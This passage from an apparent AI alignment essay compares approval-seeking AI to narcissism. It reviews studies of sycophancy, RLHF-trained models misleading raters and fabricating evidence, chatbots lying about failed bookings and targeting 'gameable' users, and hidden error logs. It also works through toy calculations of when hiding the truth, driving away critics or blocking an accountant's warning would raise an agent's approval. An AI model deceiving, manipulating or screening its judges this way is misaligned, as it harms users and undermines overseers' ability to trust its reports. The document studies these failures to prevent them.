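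Conflict avoidance may be part of approval-seeking rather than a competing explanation. The researchers' instructions described the anxious character as acutely aware of possible disapproval, and Approval Reward includes disapproval as a negative reward. An agent with this reward would have reason both to please people and to avoid upsetting them. The anxious character is closer to vulnerable narcissism, which involves a fear of shame, than to grandiose narcissism.

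The café example shows the difference between the two tendencies. Someone who only wanted to avoid upsetting the woman could simply not mention the missing wages. Calling the plan brilliant is more than they would need to do. The rates of excess praise suggest that current models often give such unneeded praise, especially on moral questions, although praise can also be a way to prevent conflict.

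### Shaped by approval or wanting it

Dog breeders who keep the puppies people find most appealing may, over many generations, produce dogs with large eyes. People's approval shaped this trait, but a dog doesn't have large eyes because it is trying to please anyone. In contrast, a dog is trying to get something when it stares at whoever is eating and moves to the next chair if that person ignores it.

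RLHF can shape a language model's answers by making the kinds of answers that raters liked more common. The derivation by Shapira and colleagues works whether or not the model has any idea that raters exist. An agent that wants approval, by contrast, has some concept of its judge's approval and chooses actions because it expects them to win it. In Byrnes's terms, approval has become a desire as well as a reward for such an agent.

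A model with a habit of praise and an agent that wants approval would both call the café plan brilliant, so we can't tell them apart from one flattering answer. Suppose the woman comes back with a sound plan and mentions that only harsh criticism impresses her. The model may keep praising her, but the agent will look for faults to win her approval and may invent some if it finds none.

Even this test can mislead, because a model that only follows instructions might also turn harsh when she asks it to. Stronger evidence would be a system that sought approval in ways that nobody had requested and training had never rewarded. For example, it might discourage her from showing the plan to an accountant who would notice the missing wages.

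Measurements of sycophancy mostly show that approval has shaped the models. They support the first prediction of the hypothesis, that training on approval favours pleasing answers over accurate ones, but they do not show whether any of these models wants to be liked. A brain-like AGI would be more likely to want to be liked, because it would plan ahead and form desires around whatever predicted its reward.

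The difference affects how developers could find problems. If a model only has a habit of flattery, they can test for the kinds of answers that raters rewarded. An agent that wanted approval could find ways to get it that no rater had seen.

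## Why approval-seeking looks like kindness at first

An agent that wants approval will often do what a kind person would do. If a café owner asks for a spreadsheet that adds up her costs, the easiest way to please her is to build one that works. Seeking her approval also helps her in this case, because she can try the spreadsheet before she rates it and can tell whether it works.

An approval-seeking system behaves differently from a kind one when the harm it could do is delayed, hidden or pleasant. A café owner might praise the system's advice, then run out of money six months later. She might never notice that the plan leaves out wages. Or she might enjoy the system's praise so much that she stops asking her more critical friends what they think.

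Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for language models in *Position*. They argue that training on people's preferences works well when people can judge success immediately, such as whether an answer explained something clearly or produced working code, but much less well for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. Training relies on ratings of single answers because they are easy to collect in large numbers, whereas regret may appear only weeks later and measuring it requires following up with the user.

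### Learning the truth before rating

In the earlier example, the café owner rated each answer as soon as she read it. Suppose that she now has a probability p of learning about the missing wages before she gives her rating, perhaps because an accountant calls. If she does, she gives candid criticism 8 out of 10, the answer that left out the flaw 3, and flattery 1. If she doesn't, her ratings are 4, 7 and 8 as before. On average, the three answers earn:

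candid criticism = 4 + 4p

leaving out the flaw = 7 − 4p

flattery = 8 − 7p

| Chance of learning the truth first | Candid criticism | Leaving out the flaw | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| 35% | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.55 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Flattery earns the most approval when p is below 1/3, leaving out the flaw earns the most when p is between 1/3 and 3/8, and candour earns the most above that. An agent with the same goal throughout would therefore be candid at 50% and flatter her at 20%. A developer who tested it only on work that people can check would see a helpful and honest assistant.

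Even if she learns the truth, it may not affect her rating. She may find out after she has rated the answer, or she may see that the café is losing money, blame the landlord, and remain grateful for the advice.

### How narcissistic charm wears off

Narcissistic people's popularity also depends on when others judge them. In *Why are narcissists so charming at first sight?* (2010), Back, Schmukle and Egloff studied 73 psychology students who were meeting for the first time. Each student gave a short introduction, and the others rated how much they liked the speaker. The more narcissistic students were more popular. The most attractive side of narcissism at this point was entitlement and a tendency to exploit others, which causes the most trouble later. Narcissistic students made a good impression through their clothes, confident movements, friendly expressions and humour, which others can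 notice within seconds.

*Interpersonal and intrapsychic adaptiveness of trait self-enhancement* (Paulhus, 1998) followed students who met in small discussion groups seven times over seven weeks. After the first meeting, members who had inflated views of themselves struck the others as agreeable, well adjusted and competent. By the seventh, the others rated them negatively.

Leckelt, Küfner and colleagues (2015) examined why this happens in *Behavioral processes underlying the decline of narcissists' popularity over time*. They filmed 311 people meeting in small groups for three weekly sessions, and trained raters coded their behaviour. Narcissistic people became less popular over the three weeks. Admiration, the self-promoting side of narcissism, helped at first because it made people seem assertive, but this advantage shrank. Rivalry, the hostile side, increasingly hurt people's popularity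 as they behaved arrogantly and others came to distrust them.

These results support the idea that people can at first approve of behaviour they later regret having liked. They are weaker evidence about how a machine would lose its appeal. Much of the decline came from arrogance and aggression, which a machine would have little reason to show. A machine that stayed modest and attentive could lose the approval of the person judging it only if its advice turned out badly and she connected the result with the advice.

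The setting also matters because the students had to keep meeting the same people, who could compare this week's behaviour with last week's. An AI system that serves millions of people may have many conversations that resemble first meetings, and one person's disappointment may have no effect on how the system treats the next person.

### Helping when others can see

Someone who helps only to win approval has no reason to help in secret. In *The Strategic Helper*, Konrath, Ho and Zarins (2016) argue that narcissistic people help others when it serves their own interests, such as by winning attention, and less because they care about the person they are helping.

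Some narcissistic people base their self-image on kindness. Gebauer, Sedikides and colleagues (2012) named this pattern in *Communal Narcissism*. Communal narcissists want to feel superior and admired, and they claim to be exceptionally caring rather than exceptionally skilled. The paper's questionnaire includes statements such as "I am the most helpful person I know".

Nehrlich, Gebauer and colleagues (2019) tested whether people high in communal narcissism are as helpful as they say they are in *Agentic Narcissism, Communal Narcissism, and Prosociality*. One study of 688 people measured helpful behaviour, and another of 336 asked people who knew each other to rate one another. People high in communal narcissism described themselves as more helpful than other people, but neither their behaviour nor their acquaintances' ratings showed that they were. People high in the more familiar, achievement-focused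 kind of narcissism were less helpful than others and also described themselves that way.

Communal narcissism is in some ways a closer human model of an approval-driven assistant than the boastful surgeon, because it shows that a person can strongly want to be seen as kind without being any kinder. But the communal narcissists studied overrated themselves, which a machine wouldn't need to do. Nehrlich and colleagues' comparison also doesn't show how the same person behaves with and without an audience. A direct test would give people the same chance to help in public and in secret, and measure how much less they help in secret.

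### What agreement does to people's judgement

Flattery would do little harm if it only pleased people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also changes how people see their own behaviour, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that they were. Participants then read a reply that either defended them or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one chatbot was instructed to treat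 the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on a 1-to-7 scale after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one. The two columns for imagined disputes come from separate experiments.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
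|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of letters after critical replies and 50% after sycophantic ones.

People nevertheless preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. In the live conversations, they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8–9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair. People who were told that a reply came from an AI rated it lower than people who were told it came from a human, but its agreement influenced them just as much.

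One likely reason for the change in judgement is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and considered her point of view less. In the perspective-taking experiments by Hepper and colleagues, narcissistic people felt more for a stranger once they imagined her situation. A flattering adviser may have the opposite effect on ordinary people by keeping them focused on themselves.

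The experiments included no neutral reply, an important weakness that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The results show a gap between people the chatbot defended and people it criticised, but not how much of that gap came from flattery. In the live conversations, the critical chatbot also disapproved of everyone, including any participant who had behaved well. Being less willing to apologise might be an improvement for such a person.

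### Flattering advice can still be useful

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing comparison with people who used no AI. They gave 1,500 participants a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without AI or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

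The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if that argument supported the person's initial leaning. Yet people who used it after starting with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Their accuracy on questions with a correct answer also improved by 0.12 standard deviations. In an expert survey, 82% of the 249 researchers predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

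The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect, and people who used it ended up about as far apart as people who used no AI. So flattery did influence decisions, but the ordinary chatbot's useful information outweighed it. A system might praise the café owner's plan too much and still mention the cost of insurance, which she had forgotten. She would be better off than if she had asked nobody, though someone candid would have helped her more.

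These decisions differ from the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied. Someone's answer to an investment puzzle in an experiment has little bearing on whether they are a good friend, so people may find it easier to change their minds about it. The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident in their choices on questions of personal preference, but this result is hard to interpret because flattery could also increase confidence.

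The two studies appear to disagree about whether people like sycophancy, but they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with outright disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a large amount of agreement with a moderate amount, and their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results fit a preference for agreement that peaks in the middle, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to that peak.

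If so, approval training would keep models there. In the first study by Rehani and colleagues, participants read conversations about stress between users and chatbots that had been given various instructions about empathy. The chatbots rarely disagreed with the user.

### What happens in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often this goes badly wrong in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. The team, which included several Anthropic employees, used Claude to classify the conversations so that no person saw the users' messages.

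One study searched for conversations in which an AI could disempower a user by distorting her beliefs about reality, replacing her moral judgement with its own, or taking over decisions that ought to reflect her values. In one severe case of reality distortion, the AI confirmed a user's belief that relatives and government agencies were conspiring to follow her. Severe distortion of reality was rare, at 0.076% of conversations, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases.

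Potential for disempowerment was concentrated in conversations where people have trouble checking the answer. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Most often, the AI agreed too readily with something the user already believed, and the user then built on that agreement. The AI rarely invented false information in these conversations.

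Sharma and colleagues found that, in a separate set of conversations on which users had chosen to leave feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This was true for all three kinds of disempowerment. They also found that a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

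One would expect this pattern if people sometimes approved of responses that were bad for them, but it is only a correlation. People who leave feedback may differ from those who don't, and someone in distress might give a thumbs-up because they are relieved to be heard. Most of the flagged conversations showed only a risk of harm, since the researchers could rarely see what happened afterwards.

The harm was visible in a small number of conversations. Some users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that the AI had written, then came back regretting it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others adopted false beliefs that the AI had confirmed and acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of this second group kept believing them. In terms of the café example, their p was close to zero, because the advice that harmed them had also convinced them it was right. Waiting longer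 before asking for a rating would not have helped, since these users still saw nothing to complain about.

### Ratings with hindsight

For harm that people do recognise later, one remedy is to show them the outcome before they rate the advice. Real outcomes take time, and letting people come to harm in order to collect better ratings would be wrong. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore simulate them. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has four steps:

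1. The AI gives advice.
2. A real or simulated user acts on it, for example by buying a television.
3. A second model predicts the result, such as whether the television has the feature the user needed.
4. The user or another judge rates the advice with this result in view.

In ordinary RLHF, the judge predicts how the AI's advice will turn out, so the AI can raise its rating by making her too optimistic. In hindsight simulation, a model without access to the advice makes the prediction. That prediction may be wrong, but the AI can't make it more favorable by misleading the judge.

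The researchers tested this with small Llama models acting as shop assistants, using a larger Llama model to play the customers and predict the outcomes. Customers could not see the products' features and had to ask the assistant. With ordinary RLHF, customers became more satisfied as training continued, but their purchases got worse. In one example, a customer needed an 8K television, but the shop had none. The assistant trained with RLHF claimed that two of the televisions were 8K, while the assistant trained with hindsight said that none were.

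Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. Each person had a requirement to meet. They rated the assistant after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The benefit score was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that did.

| | Trained with RLHF | Trained with hindsight |
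|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, customers of the first assistant would have been better off buying nothing. Yet the assistants' initial ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

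This is good evidence that delaying the rating can change what a model learns, at least in a simple setting. The shoppers were acting out requirements the researchers gave them, and a simulator can easily check whether a television has a feature. Predicting whether a woman will be happier in five years if she opens a café is much harder. The researchers acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more adaptable simulation.

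Anderson and colleagues propose a broader version of the idea, in which companies offer an optional mode that developers train and test on long-term results such as regret and progress towards a person's goals. Users could ask the system to coach and challenge them, and could overrule it when they disagreed. This would suit a café owner who knew she tended to ignore bad news. Someone who mainly wanted encouragement would probably leave it off.

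Hindsight feedback raises p without changing the agent's goal. The agent would be honest about the wages as long as the café owner was sure to learn the truth before rating its advice, but it would have an equally strong reason to keep the truth from her if it could.

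## Deceiving, choosing and dismissing the people who judge

### What hiding the truth is worth

So far, we have assumed a fixed chance that the café owner learns about the missing wages before she rates the advice. An agent that plans ahead may be able to lower that chance by telling her that an accountant would be a waste of money, or by mentioning the missing wages only on page 40 of a report she won't finish.

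If she would normally have a 50% chance of learning the truth, candour scores the agent 6 out of 10 and flattery 4.5, so the agent does best by being candid. If it can cut her chance to 10%, flattery scores 8 − 7 × 0.1 = 7.3. Hiding the truth therefore gains the agent up to 1.3 points over candour, and it will do so if the effort and risk take away less than that. Even if she would give it 0 for hiding something, hiding would still score better on average as long as the chance of getting caught was below about 18%.

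The next table repeats the calculation for other starting points. It assumes that hiding always cuts her chance to 10%.

| Chance of learning the truth without hiding | Best score without hiding | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.6 (flattery) | 0.7 |
| 35% | 5.6 (leaving out the flaw) | 1.7 |
| 50% | 6.0 (candour) | 1.3 |
| 80% | 7.2 (candour) | 0.1 |
| 100% | 8.0 (candour) | none |

Better checking makes the agent's advice more honest, but it doesn't steadily reduce the agent's incentive to hide things. Raising checking from 20% to 35% more than doubles the benefit of hiding them.

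### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

People who rate AI systems often can't see much of the work those systems do. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards in that situation. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so if the log shows nothing, the user can't tell whether the assistant tried and failed or never tried.

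An example with invented numbers shows why hiding errors can score better than showing them. A successful installation is worth 5 to the user, a visible failure is worth −3, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because she doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Not trying is worth 0. Attempts succeed half the time. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so she values an empty log at −1.

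| What the assistant does | Average true value | Average value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0 | 2 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

RLHF learns from the last column, so it would train the assistant to hide errors. Showing errors would score higher only if the user believed that a log without error messages hid a failure more than 60% of the time.

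Lang and colleagues call this **deceptive inflation**. The system looks better to people than it would if it behaved in the best possible way, and they overestimate it more. The other failure they describe is **overjustification**, in which people underestimate the system less but it achieves less for them. They give the example of a PhD student who meets his adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next. If he spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser gets a more accurate picture of his efforts, but the project suffers.

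Overjustification doesn't require false beliefs. An agent strongly driven to get credit could waste much of its judge's time by truthfully showing her everything it had done.

They also prove that training on appearances leads to at least one of these failures whenever it picks a behaviour that looks best but isn't. The reason is easiest to see from a sum of averages:

how good it looks = how good it is + overestimate − underestimate

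If one behaviour looks better than another but is actually worse, people must either overestimate it more, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification.

The proof assumes unlimited feedback and a rater whose view depends only on what happened. It doesn't cover a system that tells the rater things went well, which would be another way to mislead her. The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require intent, so a trained habit of hiding errors would meet it.

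A rater who knew exactly how the system tended to behave, and reasoned perfectly, would not overrate it on average. Real raters don't have that knowledge, so Lang and colleagues tried a training method that accounts for what the rater can't see. In four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, the method found the best behaviour in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the system still hid errors because the user's choices didn't reveal enough about what she wanted.

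### Models that learned to convince raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real people. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

They then asked people to judge the results. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

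RLHF raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. The raters also got worse at spotting mistakes. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong result as correct. The two versions of the reading task used different reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
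|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters ended up misjudging 58.5% of all answers. They would have done better by tossing a coin.

The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, a model made up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. In the programming task, training had rewarded programs that passed their two simplest tests, because the students mostly wrote simple tests. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed.

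The raters weren't being lazy, since students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for work that was actually correct, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

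The time limits probably made the raters easier to mislead, and the experiment covered only two tasks. It also can't show that the models were trying to mislead anyone. The researchers tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF models, so their internal activity didn't look like planned sabotage.

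### Models that picked out susceptible users

Those models had no information about the person who would judge each answer, but a chatbot that learns from its users' own feedback can adjust to each of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users to study what such a chatbot might learn.

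In one setting, a user asked a chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lie, but the chatbot began to discourage users from booking, which made the failed booking irrelevant if they gave up. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

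In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most gave better ratings for responsible advice, but a minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and give everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers had told the chatbot that many of the gameable users were gullible or dependent on it, but the result held when they left this out.

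The café example shows why such a small minority matters. Suppose 98 of 100 owners rate candour 8 and flattery 1, while the other two rate candour 4 and flattery 8.

| Strategy | Total approval |
|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 792 |
| Flatter everyone | 114 |
| Flatter only the two | 800 |

Targeting adds only 1% to the total, but the reward doesn't penalize it. A tester who read 30 of the 100 conversations would miss both flattered owners about half the time.

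Standard tests also failed to detect the harm. When 2% of users were gameable, the model's sycophancy and toxicity scores were no different from the original model's. Adding ordinary safety training data improved those scores but did little to stop the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

Williams and colleagues also asked the model to reason in private before answering. In this reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's words. When someone confronted it about treating users differently, it tended either to end the conversation or to admit and defend tailoring its answers. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the appeals to users' wellbeing could be learned rationalisations rather than the actual reasons for its advice.

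The experiment's largest weakness is that other language models played the users. Some later evidence suggests that real users can be gamed too. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often to potentially disempowering conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed that a large company would train on such ratings. Neither case shows a deployed model learning to find susceptible people and treat them differently, a behavior so far shown only in simulation.

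This resembles narcissistic exploitation. Di Giacomo and colleagues describe research in which exploitative narcissists were better than others at recognising negative emotions, which they explain as a search for vulnerable people to take advantage of. They conclude that patients' cognitive empathy, the underlying skill, is intact, but write elsewhere in the same review that it seems damaged. The model needed much less than empathy, since it only had to learn which descriptions of users went with which ratings.

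### Five ways to escape disapproval

An approval-seeker can also stop disapproval from hurting. Byrnes lists five ways someone's disapproval may fail to produce negative Approval Reward, and *Social drives 1* explains the same five for Sympathy Reward. Each affects a different part of his circuit, or the same part by a different route. The last column covers what a designer could do about each one in an AGI.

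| Escape | Effect on the circuit | Possible safeguard in an AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Not paying attention to the critic | The flag for thinking about a person stays off | Make attending to people rewarding |
| Attending, but not reacting to the critic as a person | The flag stays off | Train a reliable detector of people |
| Seeing the critic as an enemy | The friend-or-enemy setting turns negative | Fix the setting at "friend" |
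| Seeing the critic as unimportant | Arousal falls | Fix whose approval counts |
| Thinking that the critic approves | The estimate of her feelings is wrong | Improve the AGI's concepts of feelings |

People can mislead, choose or dismiss their judges by accident, but they also have a motive to do so because disapproval is unpleasant. If your friends think your hobby is ridiculous, you may stop mentioning it to them and eventually find friends who share it.

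Byrnes thinks the harder question is why people don't always escape unpleasant thoughts. He suggests that when a friend is suffering, anxiety can force our attention back to it even if we would rather ignore it. The same is probably true of criticism, since a rude remark can keep someone awake at night.

Research on narcissism gives some support to each escape. Grandiose narcissists report feeling less distress when others are distressed, which di Giacomo and colleagues interpret as detachment or a lack of awareness. The researchers also suggest that patients with NPD find other people's emotions threatening and detach to protect themselves. This would fit either of the first two escapes, though it concerns other people's distress rather than their disapproval.

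The review also describes vulnerable narcissists as protecting their fragile self-worth by playing down how much their relationships matter, which is close to treating a critic as unimportant. The closest example of misreading a reaction is Rhodewalt and Eddings's rejection experiment, in which narcissistic people remembered a more flattering romantic past. But vulnerable narcissism also goes with a fear of being laughed at, and someone with that fear is more likely to see mockery where there is none than to miss it.

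None of these strategies seems to work very well. In the diary studies, the self-esteem of people high in narcissism followed the quality of their interactions more closely than other people's did. If they could reliably ignore disapproval, a bad conversation should have affected them less.

### Treating critics as enemies

The third escape has the clearest parallel in narcissism. According to di Giacomo and colleagues, people high in narcissism respond aggressively to someone who challenges them, presumably to regain self-esteem and dominance. The reviewers add that narcissistic patients tend to see others as alien or hostile. If asked too early in therapy to consider another person's point of view, these patients can feel they are being asked to take the enemy's side.

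In Byrnes's model, once the surgeon from the dinner table sees his colleague as an enemy, her annoyance stops hurting him and becomes rewarding, so he may start provoking her on purpose. The review describes a similar pattern called "affective dissonance", in which a person feels the opposite of what the situation would normally call for, such as joy at someone's misfortune. Researchers have linked it to rivalry. However, even the most rivalrous people in Burgmer and colleagues' study felt bad when a friend failed, so the reversal may be limited to people they already dislike.

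Narcissistic aggression is a poor guide to how an approval-driven AGI would treat its critics, for three reasons. First, some of this aggression seems to come from entitlement, which has no counterpart in Approval Reward. Entitlement was the best predictor of being an offender in a study that compared male prisoners with men who had no criminal history. Second, an AGI with its friend-or-enemy setting fixed at "friend" would never enjoy a critic's displeasure. Third, open hostility would usually reduce the approval the AGI receives.

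An approval-driven AGI would lose less approval by manipulating its judges than by being aggressive toward them. In a study of adolescents high in narcissism, those with more empathy were less aggressive. Di Giacomo and colleagues suggest that concern for others may lead these adolescents to look for different ways of reaching their social goals, including manipulation. An AGI could turn to manipulation without any such concern, simply because its judges dislike aggression.

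Fixing the setting would also not stop the AGI from seeing a critic as an obstacle. Even if the café owner's accountant were not one of its judges, and his opinion of the AGI brought it no reward or punishment, he could still phone the owner and change her opinion of it.

### Choosing who judges

Byrnes gives two reasons why powerful people often end up surrounded by flatterers. First, they can choose their company, and Approval Reward makes flatterers pleasant to have around. Second, their subordinates have Approval Reward too. People care most about approval from those who seem important, so someone who was frank when he took the job may become a flatterer. Byrnes considers himself unusually frank, but says he has felt a strong pull to please the few famous people he has met and admired.

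The first process could affect an AGI even if its programmers decided whose approval counted, because the AGI might still influence which of those people it dealt with. Suppose it advises ten café owners and disapproval gives negative reward. Eight owners give it 3 points each and two give it −2 each.

| | Total reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| All ten owners | 20 | 2.0 |
| After the two critics leave | 24 | 3.0 |

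The AGI benefits when its critics leave, even though its advice to everyone else is no better. It could drive critics away without attacking anyone, for instance by being slow and unhelpful when they called.

Whether an AGI gains when critics leave can depend on whether programmers reward its total or its average approval. If the two critics had each given 1 point instead of −2, an AGI rewarded for its total would have gained by keeping them, while one rewarded for its average would still have gained if they left. A developer who watched only the average would see the same misleading improvement even if the critics had left for their own reasons.

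An AGI's judges could also become easier to please without the AGI selecting or deceiving them. If people came to think of it as important, they might start wanting its approval and become reluctant to tell it that it was wrong.

### The brainwashing argument

Hiding the truth can raise the agent's score only to a limited extent. Even if the café owner had no chance of learning about the wages, flattery would score 8 out of 10. To score higher, the agent would have to change how she feels about it.

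*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents a debate between an imaginary pessimist and an imaginary optimist, and Byrnes says he spent a long time going back and forth between them. The pessimist argues that a superintelligence that wanted people's admiration would brainwash them into "adoring fans", then alter their brains so that they could feel far more adulation than any human can now.

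The argument needs at least five premises:

1. The AGI wants people to admire it in the future, and plans to bring this about.
2. It always prefers more admiration to less.
3. Admiration is worth as much to it when it has brainwashed people into feeling it.
4. It can change people's minds without anyone stopping it.
5. Nothing else it wants outweighs the extra admiration.

The first premise doesn't follow automatically from Approval Reward, because someone can enjoy a friend's pleasure without planning for lasting prestige. The second premise is plausible unless programmers limit the reward.

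People might reject the third premise because praise from someone they had brainwashed would seem worthless. Morf and Rhodewalt's narcissist has a milder version of this problem, because he needs praise as evidence that he is exceptional. A machine with Approval Reward would not need that evidence, since Byrnes's circuit responds to how someone seems to feel, whatever caused the feeling. The machine would care how it won admiration only if it had learned to want honest admiration in particular.

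The pessimist also uses the fourth premise, about power, in a second argument. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist replies that this picture comes to mind only because getting caught is plausible. A superintelligence could find lies that nobody would discover, and nothing would then stop it from telling them. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation between people of similar power, who can catch and shame one another, but it would not make a superintelligence treat humans well.

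The optimist doubts that power corrupts people so reliably. He cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. One leader is weak evidence, and Lee's power was not absolute. The optimist objects mainly to the fifth premise, because an AGI might also take pride in being honest.

One setting used by Williams and colleagues resembles a small part of this argument, though experiments on language models can't test all of it. Simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave the rest of the conversation higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Training had favoured changing what users did because they gave higher ratings when they felt good afterwards.

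The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, and they built in the link between harmful choices and better ratings. The conversations were also very short. When the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, harm did not increase significantly, but the training was too unstable to show whether a better method would increase it.

Neither this experiment nor the one by Wen and colleagues shows a trained model attacking its critics. When someone confronted the model that targeted gameable users, it withdrew or defended itself. Neither experiment included a third person who could warn the judge, so the models had nobody to discredit. Researchers could test this better by telling a model that an accountant is about to correct its advice and giving it a chance to keep his message from the café owner.

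## Whether approval can be internalised as honest pride

An adviser that keeps the accountant's message from the café owner wants her good opinion and doesn't care whether it deserves it. Many people also want to deserve the approval they get. *The sense of should* (Theriault, Young and Barrett, 2021) starts from a passage in which Adam Smith argued that society depends on this further desire. Smith thought that enjoying praise and disliking blame would only make people want to appear fit for society. To be "really fit", they also need a desire to be what others ought to approve of. If an approval-driven AGI could acquire this second desire, it might stay honest even when a lie would please people more, and the hypothesis would be wrong.

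Theriault and colleagues make a distinction that Smith didn't, between wanting a good reputation and feeling a "sense of should", an obligation to do what others expect even when it brings no reward. Someone might suppress a cough in a quiet hallway for this reason. Suppose a friend of the café owner notices the missing wages. If he wants a good reputation, he will speak up only if he expects her to think well of him for it. He may also feel obliged to speak up because others expect him to. The researchers suggest that people learn this feeling, and that it is an anxiety about acting unexpectedly, since unexpected actions make other people's behaviour harder to predict.

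If a café owner expects encouragement, a "sense of should", the felt pressure to do what others expect, would keep her friend from criticising her plans. If he personally values honesty, he has a reason to tell her what he thinks even though she expects encouragement. Theriault and colleagues call this moral obligation. A machine could therefore stop chasing praise and still flatter people because they expected it. Its pride would prevent flattery only if it worked like moral obligation.

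### Judging plans by present standards

*Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano hosted on Arbital, proposes a different way for an agent to use approval. In its example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In practice, Hugh rarely has to rate anything.

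Arthur chooses actions that Hugh would think are good, rather than trying to bring about high ratings later. In chess, he passes over a better move if Hugh would prefer another. His decisions are therefore limited by whichever of them is less able. Christiano hopes to loosen this limit by having Arthur predict what Hugh would say after hours of thought, with help from assistants and powerful computers.

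He also expects mistakes to do less damage than they would in an agent with a fixed goal. If Hugh were apathetic and judged actions superficially, Arthur would do careless work but wouldn't hide it unless Hugh approved of hiding it. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to conceal the problem.

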